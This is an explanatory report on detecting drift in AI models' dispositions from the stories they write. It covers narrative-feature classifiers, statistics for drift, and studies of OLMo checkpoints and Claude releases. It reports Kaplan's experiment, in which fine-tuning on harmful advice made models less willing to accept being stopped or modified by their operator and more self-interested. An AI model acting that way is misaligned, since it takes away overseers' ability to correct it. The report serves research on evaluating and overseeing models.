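1. GPT-5.1 filled in a detailed form for each of 600 stories, six for each of 100 prompts. The form covered ten aspects of narrative, such as the characters, the causes of events, the order in which the story tells them, and what it withholds from the reader.
2. GPT-5.1 compared the forms for the same prompt, without knowing who wrote which story, and noted where they differed.
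3. From these notes, it proposed questions with a fixed set of answers. An example is "How often does the narrative jump across time?", on a scale from 1 to 5. Three rounds produced 408 questions, and merging near-duplicates left 304.
4. Gemini 3 Flash read every story and answered all 304 questions, one aspect at a time.

The forms in the first step make the process focus more on plot. In an early trial, when Russell and colleagues had GPT-5.1 compare the raw stories, it proposed more questions about style, such as humour and vocabulary. The scorer in the last step gives much the same answers when run again.

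Russell and colleagues then removed 47 features that depended on style, leaving 257 about narrative. They trained a classifier, which combines hundreds of small decision trees, to identify a story's author from the answers about it. They tested it on about 1,380 prompts that were not used in training.

Their main measure is macro-F1, which Brei and colleagues also used to test CASPER's labels. It is built from F1, which combines precision (here, how many of the stories labelled "human" really are) and recall (how many of the human stories the classifier finds):

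F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of the F1 scores for each class, so a small class counts as much as a large one. This matters because models wrote five of every six stories in the test. A program that always answered "AI" would be right 83% of the time, but its macro-F1 would be 45%, because its F1 would be 91% for model-written stories and zero for human ones.

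| What the classifier uses | Human or AI (macro-F1) | Which of six sources (macro-F1) |
|---|---|---|
| 257 narrative features | 93.2% | 68.4% |
| 39 style features | 85.8% | 60.4% |
| All 304 features | 96.0% | 77.3% |
| 30 core narrative features | 84.8% | 46.5% |
| The text itself (ModernBERT, a small language model) | 99.9% | 99.8% |

A classifier using narrative features scores highest on human writers (88.5%), Claude (77.1%) and GPT (73.0%). It scores between 55% and 60% on the other three models, mostly because it confuses them with one another. Guessing among the six sources would score about 17%, so narrative features carry a good deal of information about a story's source.

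The last row of the table shows that wording identifies a story's author almost every time, so the text itself is the better choice when attribution is the only goal. Wording would probably also distinguish two versions of one model. Narrative features are worth the extra work because they show what differs and remain useful when the wording changes. When Russell and colleagues had Gemini rewrite clichés and overblown passages in 278 of its own stories, the classifier's macro-F1 fell only from 95.5% to 93.9%.

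Length does not explain the result either. Human stories in the test were longer on average, but the narrative score stayed at 93.2% on a subset of stories matched for length.

### How human and model-written stories differ

These are some of the largest differences between human stories and the five models' stories taken together:

| Feature | Human stories | Model-written stories |
|---|---|---|
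| The narrator comments on the theme | 52% | 77% |
| Emotions appear mainly through the body | 38% | 81% |
| There are no subplots | 57% | 79% |
| The protagonist's own choice settles the plot | 46% | 69% |
| The resolution comes from inner understanding | 27% | 47% |
| The protagonist's choices are morally mixed | 59% | 38% |
| The story refers to other works by name | 47% | 24% |

A person might write that a character felt afraid, while a model would describe a tightening chest and a cold sweat. Human stories also jump about in time slightly more, with an average of 2.40 on the five-point scale compared with 2.12. (The article says that 67% of human stories and 39% of model-written ones break the fourth wall, but its full results list these as average scores of 0.67 and 0.39, not percentages.)

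Some of these gaps may come from how Russell and colleagues made the prompts. The models worked from a summary of at most 120 words, which the human authors never saw. A summary that short would tend to keep a story's main plot and lose its subplots, which may explain why the models wrote fewer subplots. Comparisons between models avoid this problem because all five received the same prompts.

Moralising is the story feature with the most obvious counterpart in a model's behaviour. Model-written stories averaged 3.94 out of 5 for stating their themes or morals explicitly, compared with 3.28 for human ones. A model that explains the lesson of every story might also lecture its users. Russell and colleagues did not test this, and a habit picked up from children's fiction would produce the same score.

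### Profiles of Claude, GPT and Gemini

Russell and colleagues also looked for features that set one source apart from the rest. They call these fingerprints, and found 26 for Claude, 11 each for GPT and Gemini, 7 for DeepSeek and 3 for Kimi.

Claude's stories are restrained. Events escalate less than in stories from any other source, the narrative voice is the most uniform, and dream sequences are rare. Claude often adds an epilogue. 62% of its stories honour and continue literary tradition instead of challenging it, compared with 39% to 56% for the other sources.

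GPT writes more about social life. Gossip or rumour matters to the plot in 64% of its stories, compared with 44% to 55% elsewhere, and its casts are as large and connected as those of human writers. Its narrators tend to look back on events from years or decades later. It subverts the reader's expectations in 41% of its stories, compared with 27% to 36% for the other models, and often leaves a reconciliation uncertain.

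Gemini's stories have the tidiest endings, with a long winding-down after the climax. They also have the bleakest settings, and the scorer marked 88% of the stories as bleak and oppressive. Gemini is more likely than the other models to show a protagonist's social circle growing. Since a Gemini model did the scoring, Gemini's profile is worth checking with a scorer from another company.

These profiles describe differences in how models tell stories. The differences hold across thousands of prompts, and Russell and colleagues kept only features whose importance persisted when they repeatedly resampled the prompts. But they tested only one version of each model, at one date, so the profiles contain no information about drift. The profiles also don't show how much two versions from the same company would differ, though they would probably differ less than Claude and GPT do.

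To compare two versions with this method, the developer should repeat the second and third steps with the versions' own stories, because questions that separate Claude from GPT may not cover what changed. The developer should then test the questions on new stories, since questions chosen to separate one sample will always separate that sample fairly well. If gossip drove the plot in 64% of the old version's stories and 50% of the new version's, the storytelling would have changed, but that alone would not show that the new version was better at keeping users' secrets.

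## Repeating the measurement and telling drift from noise

A fall from 64% to 50% in stories that turn on gossip means little until the developer knows how large a gap two samples from an unchanged model would show. Several things can produce a gap when the model has stayed the same, and each needs its own check:

| Source of noise | How to measure it |
|---|---|
| Random sampling of stories | Draw a second set from the same version |
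| Choice of prompts | See how much the result varies from prompt to prompt |
| Random start of a topic model | Fit it again with other seeds |
| Automatic scorer | Score the same stories twice, and compare with human readers |
| Server | Run the same version on another machine or date |

### Kaplan's calibrated instrument

The best design to copy is Kaplan's, from October 2026. Its procedure carries over to fiction, though its numbers may not, because it uses direct questions instead of stories.

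Kaplan tested two small open models, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B. Thirty questions were about self-interest, such as whether the model would turn down resources its task didn't need, and thirty were about whether it would let its operator stop or modify it. Each question came in six wordings. Another 35 prompts were plainly harmful requests. A separate language model classified every reply. The score was the percentage of replies classified as aligned, and drift is the change in that percentage.

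For the null test, every configuration of each model answered every question twice. On self-interest, the two samples typically differed by about 3 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval for the difference excluded zero in 2 of 40 configurations, the number expected by chance. A developer can do the same with stories by collecting a second set from the old version and running the whole analysis on the two sets as if they came from different models.

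An instrument that reads zero when nothing has changed might also read zero when something has. Kaplan therefore created drift on purpose, by fine-tuning the models on 6,000 answers to medical questions. The share of subtly harmful answers, which Kaplan calls the dose, ranged from 0% to 100%. The 0% model served as the baseline because fine-tuning on good advice has effects of its own: it made Llama refuse 19 percentage points fewer harmful requests. These are the changes in Qwen's self-interest score, in percentage points:

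| Harmful share of training data | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning switched on | 0.0 | −0.9 | −1.2 | −8.7 | −12.1 |
| Reasoning switched off | −4.7 | −15.0 | −30.4 | −36.1 | −42.9 |

The model trained on 75% harmful advice was indistinguishable from the baseline with reasoning on but showed a 30-point drop with reasoning off. A developer who collects stories only with reasoning on could miss a similar change, so it makes sense to collect a set in each mode if the model allows it.

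Kaplan summarises precision as the minimum detectable drift, which is 2.8 standard errors. An estimate is significant at the 5% level when it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true drift were exactly 1.96 standard errors, the estimate would fall short of that threshold half the time because of random error. Adding 0.84 standard errors raises the chance of detection to 80%, and 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8. For a 90% chance, the minimum is 1.16 times as large. The minimum detectable drift was about 3 points for Qwen with reasoning on, where about 95% of replies were aligned and there was little variation. It was 6.5 to 11 points for Llama and for Qwen with reasoning off.

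In Kaplan's self-interest comparisons, the models' own randomness accounted for 73% to 96% of the variability, and the scorer accounted for 2% to 16%. Asking more questions would therefore have improved precision a lot, while better scoring would have improved it very little.

The unmodified Qwen scored 2.8 points lower on a later server than on the first, with a confidence interval from −5.6 to −0.3. When Kaplan set aside replies that took no position, such as those that misread the question, the gap shrank to −0.3. So the gap may have come from confused replies that the classifier had to force into a category, rather than from a change in what the model would do. Stories in which nobody is corrected pose the same problem for a measure of accepting correction, so they should have their own category. The developer should also run both versions on the same machine. Customers of a closed model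 can't arrange that, but they can alternate requests between the versions and repeat the null test on another day.

Nobody seems to have published a dose series for fiction. The obvious experiment would be to ask Kaplan's fine-tuned models for stories and see which narrative features change as the dose rises. The developer could also run a check that needs no training, by replacing 5%, 10% and then 20% of the old version's stories with stories from another company's model and finding the smallest share that the analysis detects. That would test the statistics, but not whether the features are related to a disposition.

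### How far to trust the scorer

Russell and colleagues tested the model that answered their 304 questions about each story by running it five times on the same material. They report a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.90. Alpha compares how often scores for the same item differ (Dₒ) with how often scores picked at random from all the items differ (Dₑ):

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance, so at 0.90 the runs disagreed a tenth as often as random pairs would. Russell and colleagues used the version for unordered categories, which treats 4 and 5 on a five-point scale as disagreeing just as much as 1 and 5.

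Repeatable answers can be repeatably wrong, so they also had two people answer 240 of the questions across 12 stories. For this comparison they used Cohen's kappa, which corrects the observed agreement between two raters (pₒ) for the agreement expected by chance (pₑ):

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Correcting for chance agreement matters most for rare features. Suppose two readers each mark 10% of stories as containing a character who accepts correction, and they agree on 90% of stories. They would agree on 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 82% by chance alone, so kappa is only (0.90 − 0.82) / 0.18 = 0.44.

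The scorer's kappa was 0.91 with one annotator and 0.77 with the other, an average of 0.84. The annotators' kappa with each other was 0.74. These are good results, but they may overstate agreement on individual questions. The scorer's raw agreement with the annotators was 92% and 80%, barely higher than the kappas, which implies a chance agreement of only about 10%. That is very low for multiple-choice questions, probably because the calculation pooled questions with different sets of answers. On a single yes-or-no question where both raters say yes half the time, 80% agreement gives a kappa of 0.6. The 240 answers can cover at most 240 questions, so at least 64 of the 304 questions had no human check. A developer who plans to rely on one feature should have people label that feature in a few hundred stories.

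How the developer groups the questions also affects how many the scorer answers. Russell and colleagues' scorer answered 68.4% of the questions when they asked them all at once and 95.4% when they asked about one aspect of the narrative at a time.

As Kaplan argues, a scorer's biases cancel if they affect both versions equally. But a new version might write more indirectly. An apprentice who accepts correction by saying "You're right" in the old version's stories might silently pick up the broom in the new version's. Suppose characters accept correction in 12% of both versions' stories, and the scorer catches 90% of these scenes in the old version's stories but only 70% in the new version's. The measured rate then falls from 10.8% to 8.4%, although the true rate hasn't changed. A null test can't catch this error, because both of its samples share one version's style, and scoring the stories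 again would only reproduce it. The error would show up only if people labelled both versions' stories blind.

### When the topics change between runs

Topic models add noise that a fixed questionnaire avoids, because LDA's random starting guesses can change the categories from one run to the next. *Stability of Topic Modeling via Matrix Factorization* (2017) describes how a topic's top words can change order and texts can move to a different topic. In extreme cases, whole topics appear or disappear.

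Tools that sort texts into clusters, such as BERTopic, have the same weakness. *TriTopic* (2026), which proposes an alternative, reports that standard tools often reach an adjusted Rand index of only about 0.72 between runs. This index measures how often two runs agree, across all pairs of texts, on whether to put the pair in the same cluster. It is corrected for chance, so that identical groupings score 1 and unrelated ones score about 0.

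Fixing the random seed makes a topic model's result reproducible but no less arbitrary. It is better to fit the model many times and see which topics recur. *Measuring LDA Topic Stability from Clusters of Replicated Runs* (2018) fitted a 20-topic model 20 times to 270,000 notes by programmers on changes to the Firefox browser, then sorted the resulting 400 topics into 20 clusters. A topic that recurred in nearly the same form in every run got a high stability score. *Improving Reliability of Latent Dirichlet Allocation by Assessing Its Stability* (2020) also groups similar topics across runs, then uses the groups to compute a single stability score for the whole topic model.

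A topic can be stable across repeated fits and still be wrong. Magsarjav, Mitchell and colleagues (2025), in *Repeatability is not recovery*, used LDA's generative model to create 50 artificial collections of 1,000 texts each, so they knew the ten true topics. They fitted LDA 50 times to each collection and compared the full lists of word probabilities. The fitted topics resembled one another much more than they resembled the true ones. LDA found each topic's ten most common words well when the true topics shared no words, but topics in fiction overlap a great deal.

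When measuring drift, whether the gap repeats matters more than whether the topics are true. The developer could fit the topic model to the pooled stories 20 times, each from a different random start, find the topic in each fit that best matches "clock, master", and calculate the gap between versions. If the gap stays between 5 and 7 percentage points, the random start is not a serious concern. If, in eight of the fits, the topic splits in two and the gap disappears, the developer has no stable result to report.

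### Three statistics for drift

For a single feature, the simplest statistic is the difference in shares, d = p₂ − p₁, where p₁ is the share of the old version's stories that have the feature and p₂ is the share of the new version's. It is positive when the feature is more common in the new version's stories and negative when it is less common.

To compare whole mixtures of topics, the developer can use the Jensen-Shannon divergence. Let P be the old version's average topic shares, Q the new version's, and M the average of the two. Magsarjav and colleagues, who use the divergence to compare topics, give the formula as

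D(P, Q) = ½ Σ P(k) log₂(P(k) / M(k)) + ½ Σ Q(k) log₂(Q(k) / M(k))

where the sums run over the topics k. The result is 0 for identical mixtures and 1 for mixtures with no topic in common. If the old shares are 50%, 20% and 30% and the new ones are 44%, 26% and 30%, the divergence is about 0.004. Many researchers report its square root, here 0.065, which behaves like an ordinary distance.

This calculation uses averages, so it can miss a change in how topics combine within a story. Suppose every old story is half about clocks and half about the sea, while half of the new stories are entirely about clocks and the rest are entirely about the sea. The averages are the same, so the divergence is zero.

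Maximum mean discrepancy compares individual stories through their embeddings, so it can detect that kind of change. It needs a measure of similarity between two embeddings a and b, commonly k(a, b) = exp(−‖a − b‖² / 2σ²), which is 1 for identical embeddings and approaches 0 as they move apart. The setting σ determines how quickly it falls. With x for old stories and y for new ones,

MMD² = average k(x, x′) + average k(y, y′) − 2 × average k(x, y)

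where x and x′ are different stories from the same version, as are y and y′. If the average similarity is 0.62 among the old stories, 0.60 among the new ones and 0.59 between the two sets, MMD² is 0.62 + 0.60 − 1.18 = 0.04. As with other embedding measures, a clear difference may be only one of style.

A Jensen-Shannon divergence of 0.004 or 0.04 has no meaning on its own. The divergence can't be negative, so random variation pushes it above zero even when the model is unchanged. To find out how large it gets by chance, the developer can toss a coin for each prompt and, on heads, swap the version labels on that prompt's two batches of stories. Repeating this 1,000 times and recalculating the divergence each time shows what values to expect without drift. To count as evidence of drift, the real value should exceed at least 95% of the shuffled ones.

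### Why more prompts help more than more stories

In a hypothetical test, each version writes 40 stories for each of 50 prompts, or 2,000 in total, and a feature rises from 40% of stories to 44%. If all the stories were independent, the standard error of the difference would be

√(0.40 × 0.60 / 2,000 + 0.44 × 0.56 / 2,000) = 0.0156

or 1.56 percentage points. The rise is 4 / 1.56 = 2.6 standard errors (z = 2.6), comfortably above 1.96.

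Stories written to the same prompt tend to be alike. If a courtroom prompt brings out the feature in both versions of the model, comparing the versions prompt by prompt removes that shared effect. But the feature may have increased in the new version's courtroom stories and not in its sea stories, in which case the average rise depends on how many courtroom prompts the developer included.

Say this leaves a correlation of 0.05 between stories that share a prompt and a version. With m stories per prompt and a correlation of ρ, the variance grows by a factor of

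1 + (m − 1)ρ = 1 + 39 × 0.05 = 2.95

The standard error grows by the square root of that factor, to 2.68 points. Now z is only 1.5, and the minimum detectable drift is 2.8 × 2.68 = 7.5 points, so the test was unlikely to detect a rise of 4 points. In this example, even a correlation of 0.05 means that the true change varies between prompts with a standard deviation of about 16 points.

The right value of z depends on the claim. It is about 2.6 for a claim about only these 50 prompts, and 1.5 for a claim about the model's disposition, which has to cover prompts the developer didn't think of. The null test can't reveal that 2.6 is too high for the broader claim, because an unchanged model has no change that could vary between prompts.

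More stories per prompt do little to help, as these designs show:

| Prompts | Stories per prompt | Stories per version | Minimum detectable drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 40 | 2,000 | 7.5 points |
| 50 | 80 | 4,000 | 6.9 points |
| 50 | Unlimited | Unlimited | 6.2 points |
| 100 | 40 | 4,000 | 5.3 points |
| 200 | 10 | 2,000 | 5.3 points |
| 400 | 5 | 2,000 | 4.8 points |

Spreading the same 2,000 stories over 200 prompts makes drift easier to detect than writing any number of stories for the original 50. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 4-point rise, the developer would need about 176 prompts with 40 stories each, or about 346 prompts with 10 each, which takes about half as many stories.

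The prompts have to differ in substance. The AI Sydney grid swaps the animals in one fable prompt 21 times, which is closer to Kaplan's six wordings of one question than to 21 independent prompts. The 5,000 answers in the example at the start all respond to one request, so they count as a single prompt. Kaplan similarly criticizes Betley and colleagues' evaluation for having only eight questions, regardless of how many replies the researchers collected.

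The correlation of 0.05 is an assumption, and there seems to be no published estimate for stories. In Kaplan's self-interest comparisons, correlation among replies to the same question multiplied the variance by between 0.9 and 3.0. The developer can calculate the standard error without knowing the correlation, by finding the change for each of the 50 prompts and dividing the standard deviation of those changes by √50. Kaplan instead draws a new set of questions at random from the original ones, allowing repeats, recalculates the drift, and does this 10,000 times. The middle 95% of the results is the confidence interval.

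A result that is not significant does not rule out drift. Kaplan reports the largest drift within a 90% confidence interval. In this example the interval runs from −0.4 to 8.4 points, so the developer should report that a rise of up to 8.4 points remains possible.

### Testing 304 features at once

If a developer tests all 304 of Russell and colleagues' features at the 5% level and nothing has changed, about 15 will look significant anyway (304 × 0.05 = 15.2). A few of these false alarms will probably look like changes in the model's character, and it would be easy to write a persuasive explanation for each. The null test, which compares two samples from the old version, should also produce about 15 false alarms. If it produces 40, the standard errors are too small.

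The strictest remedy is to divide the 5% by the number of tests. Each feature's drift then has to reach about 3.8 standard errors instead of 1.96, and in the example with 50 prompts the minimum detectable drift rises from 7.5 points to about 12. A less strict rule, the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, limits the expected share of false alarms among the features it flags. The developer ranks the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is no greater than its rank × 0.05 / 304, and flags that feature and every feature with a smaller p-value.

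Combining all the features into one score avoids the false alarms that come from checking many features separately, but it can hide real drift. In a preliminary run, Kaplan found no clear change in a score that covered seven dispositions, although self-interest had worsened by about 18 points. The largest of seven changes may be due to chance, so Kaplan tested again with new self-interest questions and still found a drop of 12 points. A developer can likewise use new prompts to retest a handful of the features that seem to have changed. The second estimates will usually be smaller, because the first selection favours features whose changes were exaggerated by chance.

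### Nan Z. Da's critique

Literary scholars have already disputed whether computational findings are reliable. Da (2019), then a literary scholar at the University of Notre Dame, re-examined published studies in *The Computational Case against Computational Literary Studies*. She argued that the field's robust results are obvious and that "what is not obvious is not robust." She objected to unstable topics, results that depended on which common words the researchers had removed, and badly chosen comparison groups. She also argued that such methods lose too much of what makes literature complex.

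Many of the scholars Da criticised replied in Critical Inquiry's online forum, *Computational Literary Studies* (2019). Underwood pointed out that he had already compared detective stories with other fiction of the same period, as Da said he should have. Da conceded this and acknowledged that she had misstated what a 5% significance level means. Andrew Piper objected that she had chosen 14 articles without a clear rationale, whereas a well-known replication project in psychology had taken 100 studies from three journals in one year. Jannidis (2019), in *On the perceived complexity of literature*, added that errors in particular studies can't show that the whole approach must fail.

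These are good replies to the claim that the field is hopeless, but some of Da's technical objections apply to a test for drift. She reported that removing one document out of a hundred changed the topics. Underwood answered that everyone knows topics vary between runs, and that humanists mostly use them to explore a collection, not to prove a hypothesis. The developer can't use that defence, because they are testing the hypothesis that the new version has changed. They should therefore refit the topic model after dropping a random 1% of the stories, and refit it again with a different list of removed words. They should also choose the main analysis before anyone sees the new version's results.

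Da also disputed work by Hoyt Long and Richard Jean So, who had used 13 features together to recognise stream-of-consciousness writing. She showed that the most distinctive feature, a measure of varied vocabulary, stopped working when she removed a different set of common words. Long and So replied that the features were meant to work in combination and that she hadn't rerun the full model. That is a fair defence of their classifier, but a developer who reports drift in one particular feature needs that feature to be reliable by itself.

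The objection about complexity has less force here because a developer who counts how often apprentices accept correction isn't trying to explain what the stories mean. As Jannidis argues, an indicator needs to capture only the aspect being studied, just as a blood pressure cuff doesn't have to measure everything about circulation.

Da thought it was hard to avoid choosing between obvious results and fragile ones because of "the nature of literary data". Her point is strong for literary history, since nobody can produce another thousand Victorian novels to check whether a pattern repeats. But a developer comparing two versions of a model can generate another thousand stories from each in an afternoon, as long as both versions are still running.

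## What story corpora show across training stages and model versions

A few researchers have collected fiction from successive versions of one model. The most thorough comparison covers training stages, because the Allen Institute publishes a checkpoint of OLMo after each one. Comparisons of released models are much smaller.

### Four checkpoints continue the same stories

Li and colleagues used four checkpoints of the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3: the base model, then the same model after fine-tuning, after preference optimisation and after reinforcement learning. The checkpoints continued stories from three sources:

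- 3,023 stories from *The New Yorker*, published between 1945 and 2019
- 230 stories from *Tell Me a Story*, which 28 recruited writers produced in workshops
- 100 stories from StoryStar, a website where anyone can post fiction

Li and colleagues cut every story after 40%, 60%, 80% and 90% of its sentences and sampled five continuations from each checkpoint at each cut. They compared the continuations with the rest of the human author's story.

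Their first measure is how evenly a story moves between subjects. Software computes an embedding z for each sentence, and the jump between neighbouring sentences is the distance between their embeddings, dₜ = ‖zₜ − zₜ₋₁‖. The score is the coefficient of variation (CV) of the jumps in a continuation of T sentences:

CV = standard deviation of (d₂, …, d_T) / mean of (d₂, …, d_T)

Jumps of 1.0, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.4 have a mean of 1.1 and a standard deviation of 0.2, so their coefficient of variation (CV) is 0.18. Four jumps of 1.1 cover the same total distance, but their CV is 0. A story has a high CV if it dwells on one thing and then breaks off sharply.

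The second measure is emotion. A classifier gives each sentence one of 28 labels, which Li and colleagues group into families. The "conflict" family covers anger, annoyance, disapproval and disgust, and the "surprise" family covers surprise, curiosity, confusion and realisation. A sentence in which a master coldly dismisses an apprentice could therefore count as neutral, even though the characters are in conflict.

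The third measure is style. Li and colleagues computed embeddings designed to capture style and ignore content, then measured how much the style varied between continuations. They also measured its distance from human style, using the maximum mean discrepancy described earlier.

These are the results for the *New Yorker* stories:

| | Human | Base | Fine-tuning | Preference optimisation | Reinforcement learning |
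|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CV of jumps | 0.105 | 0.096 | 0.089 | 0.081 | 0.081 |
| Conflict | 20.0% | 46.7% | 10.6% | 8.4% | 7.7% |
| Surprise | 21.0% | 32.5% | 26.0% | 13.6% | 13.0% |
| Neutral | 28.7% | 13.2% | 35.0% | 43.1% | 45.1% |
| Style variance (human = 1) | 1.00 | 6.03 | 0.84 | 0.49 | 0.52 |

(The article's text gives the last conflict figure as about 7.5%, and its full results give 7.7%.)

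Li and colleagues call this pattern narrative flattening. The final checkpoint's jumps between subjects are slightly larger on average than people's (1.167 compared with 1.133), but they vary less in size, with a standard deviation of 0.095 compared with 0.117.

They also write that each successive stage narrows the stories, but this overstates the role of the last stage, reinforcement learning, which left the CV unchanged and slightly increased the variance in style. Most of the change came earlier, and different features changed at different stages. For example, the share of surprise roughly halved during preference optimisation.

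The base model's 46.7% share of conflict for *The New Yorker* is a poor starting point for measuring the fall in conflict. Its continuations for that source averaged only 12 sentences of about 41 words each, while the human ones averaged 56 sentences of about 16 words, so many of the model's were probably not ordinary prose. For the other two sources, the base model's share of conflict was close to the human one. It is safer to compare the final checkpoint with the human writers. The final checkpoint's share was lower than theirs for all three sources: 7.7% versus 20.0% for *The New Yorker*, 5.9% versus 11.2% for *Tell Me a Story*, and 5.2% versus 9.9% for StoryStar.

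The final checkpoint also wrote in much the same way whichever source it was continuing. Conflict and surprise together made up 41.0%, 26.5% and 23.2% of sentences in the three human collections, but 20.7%, 19.5% and 17.3% in its continuations. At least in OLMo, then, continuation prompts reveal the model's own habits and don't just produce imitations of the human author.

### Checks on the result

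The base model received only the story so far, while the later checkpoints also received an instruction to continue it. To see how much the instruction mattered, Li and colleagues gave it to the base model too, as plain text. These are the results for *The New Yorker*, on a matched set of stories:

| | Base, story only | Base, with instruction | Final checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| CV of jumps | 0.093 | 0.100 | 0.079 |
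| Conflict and surprise | 79.0% | 68.9% | 20.7% |
| Style variance (human = 1) | 3.02 | 0.70 | 0.37 |

The instruction explains none of the fall in CV, little of the fall in emotion, and most of the fall in style variance. The base model's figure of 6.03 in the main results is therefore weak evidence of training's effect. Comparisons among the three later checkpoints avoid this problem because all three received the same instruction.

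Differences in length don't explain the results either. Human continuations averaged 875 words and the final checkpoint's averaged 642. The gaps in CV and conflict remained when Li and colleagues adjusted for length. When they computed style from eight sentences per continuation, the final checkpoint's variance was 0.29 of the human level, lower than in the main analysis.

To test whether the CV measures anything about narrative, they shuffled the sentences within each continuation 200 times. Shuffling lowered the average human CV by 0.023 and the final checkpoint's by only 0.005. This removed about four fifths of the gap between them, so most of the gap comes from the order of the sentences rather than their content.

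One model might also seem monotonous because Li and colleagues were comparing it with hundreds of human authors. They therefore measured how much style varied among the five continuations that each checkpoint wrote from the same opening. This variance was 0.83 times the base model's after fine-tuning, 0.37 times after preference optimisation and 0.43 times after reinforcement learning.

The check on the emotion classifier is less convincing. In a test on human prose, the classifier detected only 52% of the sentences that GPT-5.5 had labelled as conflict. Li and colleagues argue that such errors can only make the gap look smaller, because the same classifier was used on both the human and the model-written text. But that holds only if it errs equally on both. It may not, because models in the StoryScope comparison conveyed emotion through physical reactions much more often than human writers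 did. If the classifier labels "he was furious" as conflict but "his jaw tightened" as neutral, training a model to write the second kind of sentence would look like a fall in conflict.

The classifier missing more conflict sentences in the model's text than in the human text is unlikely to explain the whole gap. If human writers and the final checkpoint wrote the same share of conflict sentences, and there were no false positives, the classifier would have to find 52% of those sentences in the human text and only 20% in the model's to produce the measured rates of 20.0% and 7.7%. Blind labelling by people would show how much of the gap is real.

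### Do other models flatten too?

Li and colleagues repeated the test on three other model families, comparing a base model with its finished assistant. In this table, the arrow shows the change in the percentage of sentences that express conflict or surprise, and the number in brackets is the human level on matching stories:

| Model | *The New Yorker* | *Tell Me a Story* | StoryStar |
|---|---|---|---|
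| OLMo 3 32B | 79 → 21 (41) | 45 → 20 (27) | 33 → 17 (23) |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 68 → 39 (41) | 44 → 29 (25) | 30 → 29 (23) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 68 → 35 (37) | 58 → 56 (25) | 57 → 56 (23) |
| Gemma 3 12B | 55 → 33 (33) | 48 → 28 (25) | 47 → 25 (23) |

The share fell in every case, though sometimes by only a percentage point or two. Only OLMo ended up far below the human writers. The other assistants ended up close to the human level on *New Yorker* stories and above it on the rest. So post-training seems to reduce these emotions in general, but the evidence that it leaves fiction flatter than human fiction comes mostly from OLMo.

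The CV also fell in all nine new combinations of model and source, although two of the drops for Gemma were only 0.001. Variance in style rose in four of the nine.

A smaller study of other checkpoints, *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (Nik Khah and Bahreini, 2026), avoids the problem of differing instructions by giving every checkpoint the same bare prompts. Seven checkpoints from two 7-billion-parameter families, OLMo 2 and Zephyr, each wrote 20 very short stories for each of 10 prompts, which left 1,389 stories after 11 blanks were removed. Nik Khah and Bahreini then used the base model from the other family to measure each story's average surprise per token, −log p, where p is the probability that model gave to the token that came next. Stories from the later OLMo 2 checkpoints were 7% to 9% less surprising than those from the OLMo 2 base model. For Zephyr, the drop was 24% to 25%, and nearly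 all of it came with fine-tuning.

These results don't explain why the stories changed. Li and colleagues describe theirs as "geometry, not yet mechanism" because they can locate the finished model's stories relative to human ones but can't tell which part of the training moved them. Human raters may prefer conventional stories, or the plain prose in instruction data may carry over into fiction. The training examples may also be a cause, since Hamilton and Mimno found that words such as "Elias" are more common in the data for later stages.

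### Hamilton's comparison of GPT-3 models

An earlier study, *Detecting Mode Collapse in Language Models via Narration* (Hamilton, 2024), compared 4,374 stories from three released OpenAI models descended from GPT-3. The oldest, davinci-instruct-beta, had only been fine-tuned on instructions. OpenAI added reinforcement learning from human feedback for text-davinci-003, then further training on conversation for gpt-3.5-turbo.

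Hamilton tested whether a model could still write as different kinds of author. The prompts covered every combination of two phrasings (one was "write in the style of") and three options for each of six elements: the author's education, sexual orientation, ethnicity and gender, the intended reader, and the type of story. Each model wrote one story of up to about 300 words for each of the 2 × 3⁶ = 1,458 prompts.

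BERTopic, the clustering tool described earlier, found no coherent topic in most stories by the two older models. It sorted many more of gpt-3.5-turbo's stories into specific topics, including one with the keywords "kofi, tree, village, man". The names Amara, Rachel and Mary recurred regardless of which author the prompt had asked for. Hamilton concluded that gpt-3.5-turbo showed mode collapse, meaning that it produced only a narrow part of the range it had learned from. He suspected that too much alignment training was the cause.

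The evidence is thin for a drift test. It consists of a plot of topic frequencies and Hamilton's reading of the stories, with no effect size or significance test. The plot separates gpt-3.5-turbo from the other two models but doesn't show the steady increase across all three that the article's summary suggests. Part of the result could also have a simpler explanation. If the older models wandered from subject to subject, BERTopic would have had trouble assigning their stories to any topic, and a model that stayed on one subject would have looked more repetitive. The recurring names are harder to explain that way, and they resemble what Hamilton and Mimno later counted in stories by current models.

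### Small comparisons of Claude Opus releases

Recent comparisons of successive releases are mostly informal. A reviewer for Android Authority gave the same 174-word story prompt to Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 and called the results "dramatically different". The reviewer had only one story from each model, so couldn't know whether two stories from Opus 4.7 would have differed just as much.

*Reading the Grain*, a series by an independent blogger, compares Claude Opus 4.5, 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8. Each model wrote 15 notebooks of 20 entries, for 1,200 entries in all. The entries are free journal writing, not fiction, and each model could read its earlier entries in a notebook before writing the next. Entries in the same notebook are therefore not independent, so the effective sample size for each model is closer to 15 than to 300.

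The blogger's most useful result came from testing whether the findings held up. A classifier correctly identified which of the four models had written an entry 89% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. Its accuracy fell to 71% without the first 50 words of each entry, and to 65% without information about length. Much of the apparent difference in personality came from how the models opened their entries and how long the entries were.

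Length had an even larger effect on subject matter. Opus 4.6 wrote about 2,000 words per entry and Opus 4.5 about 360. At first, Opus 4.6 seemed to lead the others in 13 of 15 topics, but an entry counted as containing a topic if a single sentence matched, so longer entries had more chances. Under the strictest control for length, Opus 4.6 kept its lead in only five topics, and Opus 4.8 led in beauty, where Opus 4.6 had seemed furthest ahead. The blogger also wrote down predictions before generating the last five notebooks from each model. Most of the predictions held, but a ranking of the models by range of subjects depended on the method of analysis.

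Larger studies of successive releases measure other things. Those that Kaplan reviews cover task performance, moral values across released editions of 14 models, and helpful or harmful behaviour in long conversations. Apparently nobody has published a comparison of current releases that uses thousands of stories from each and includes a null test.

### How much of the inference this supports

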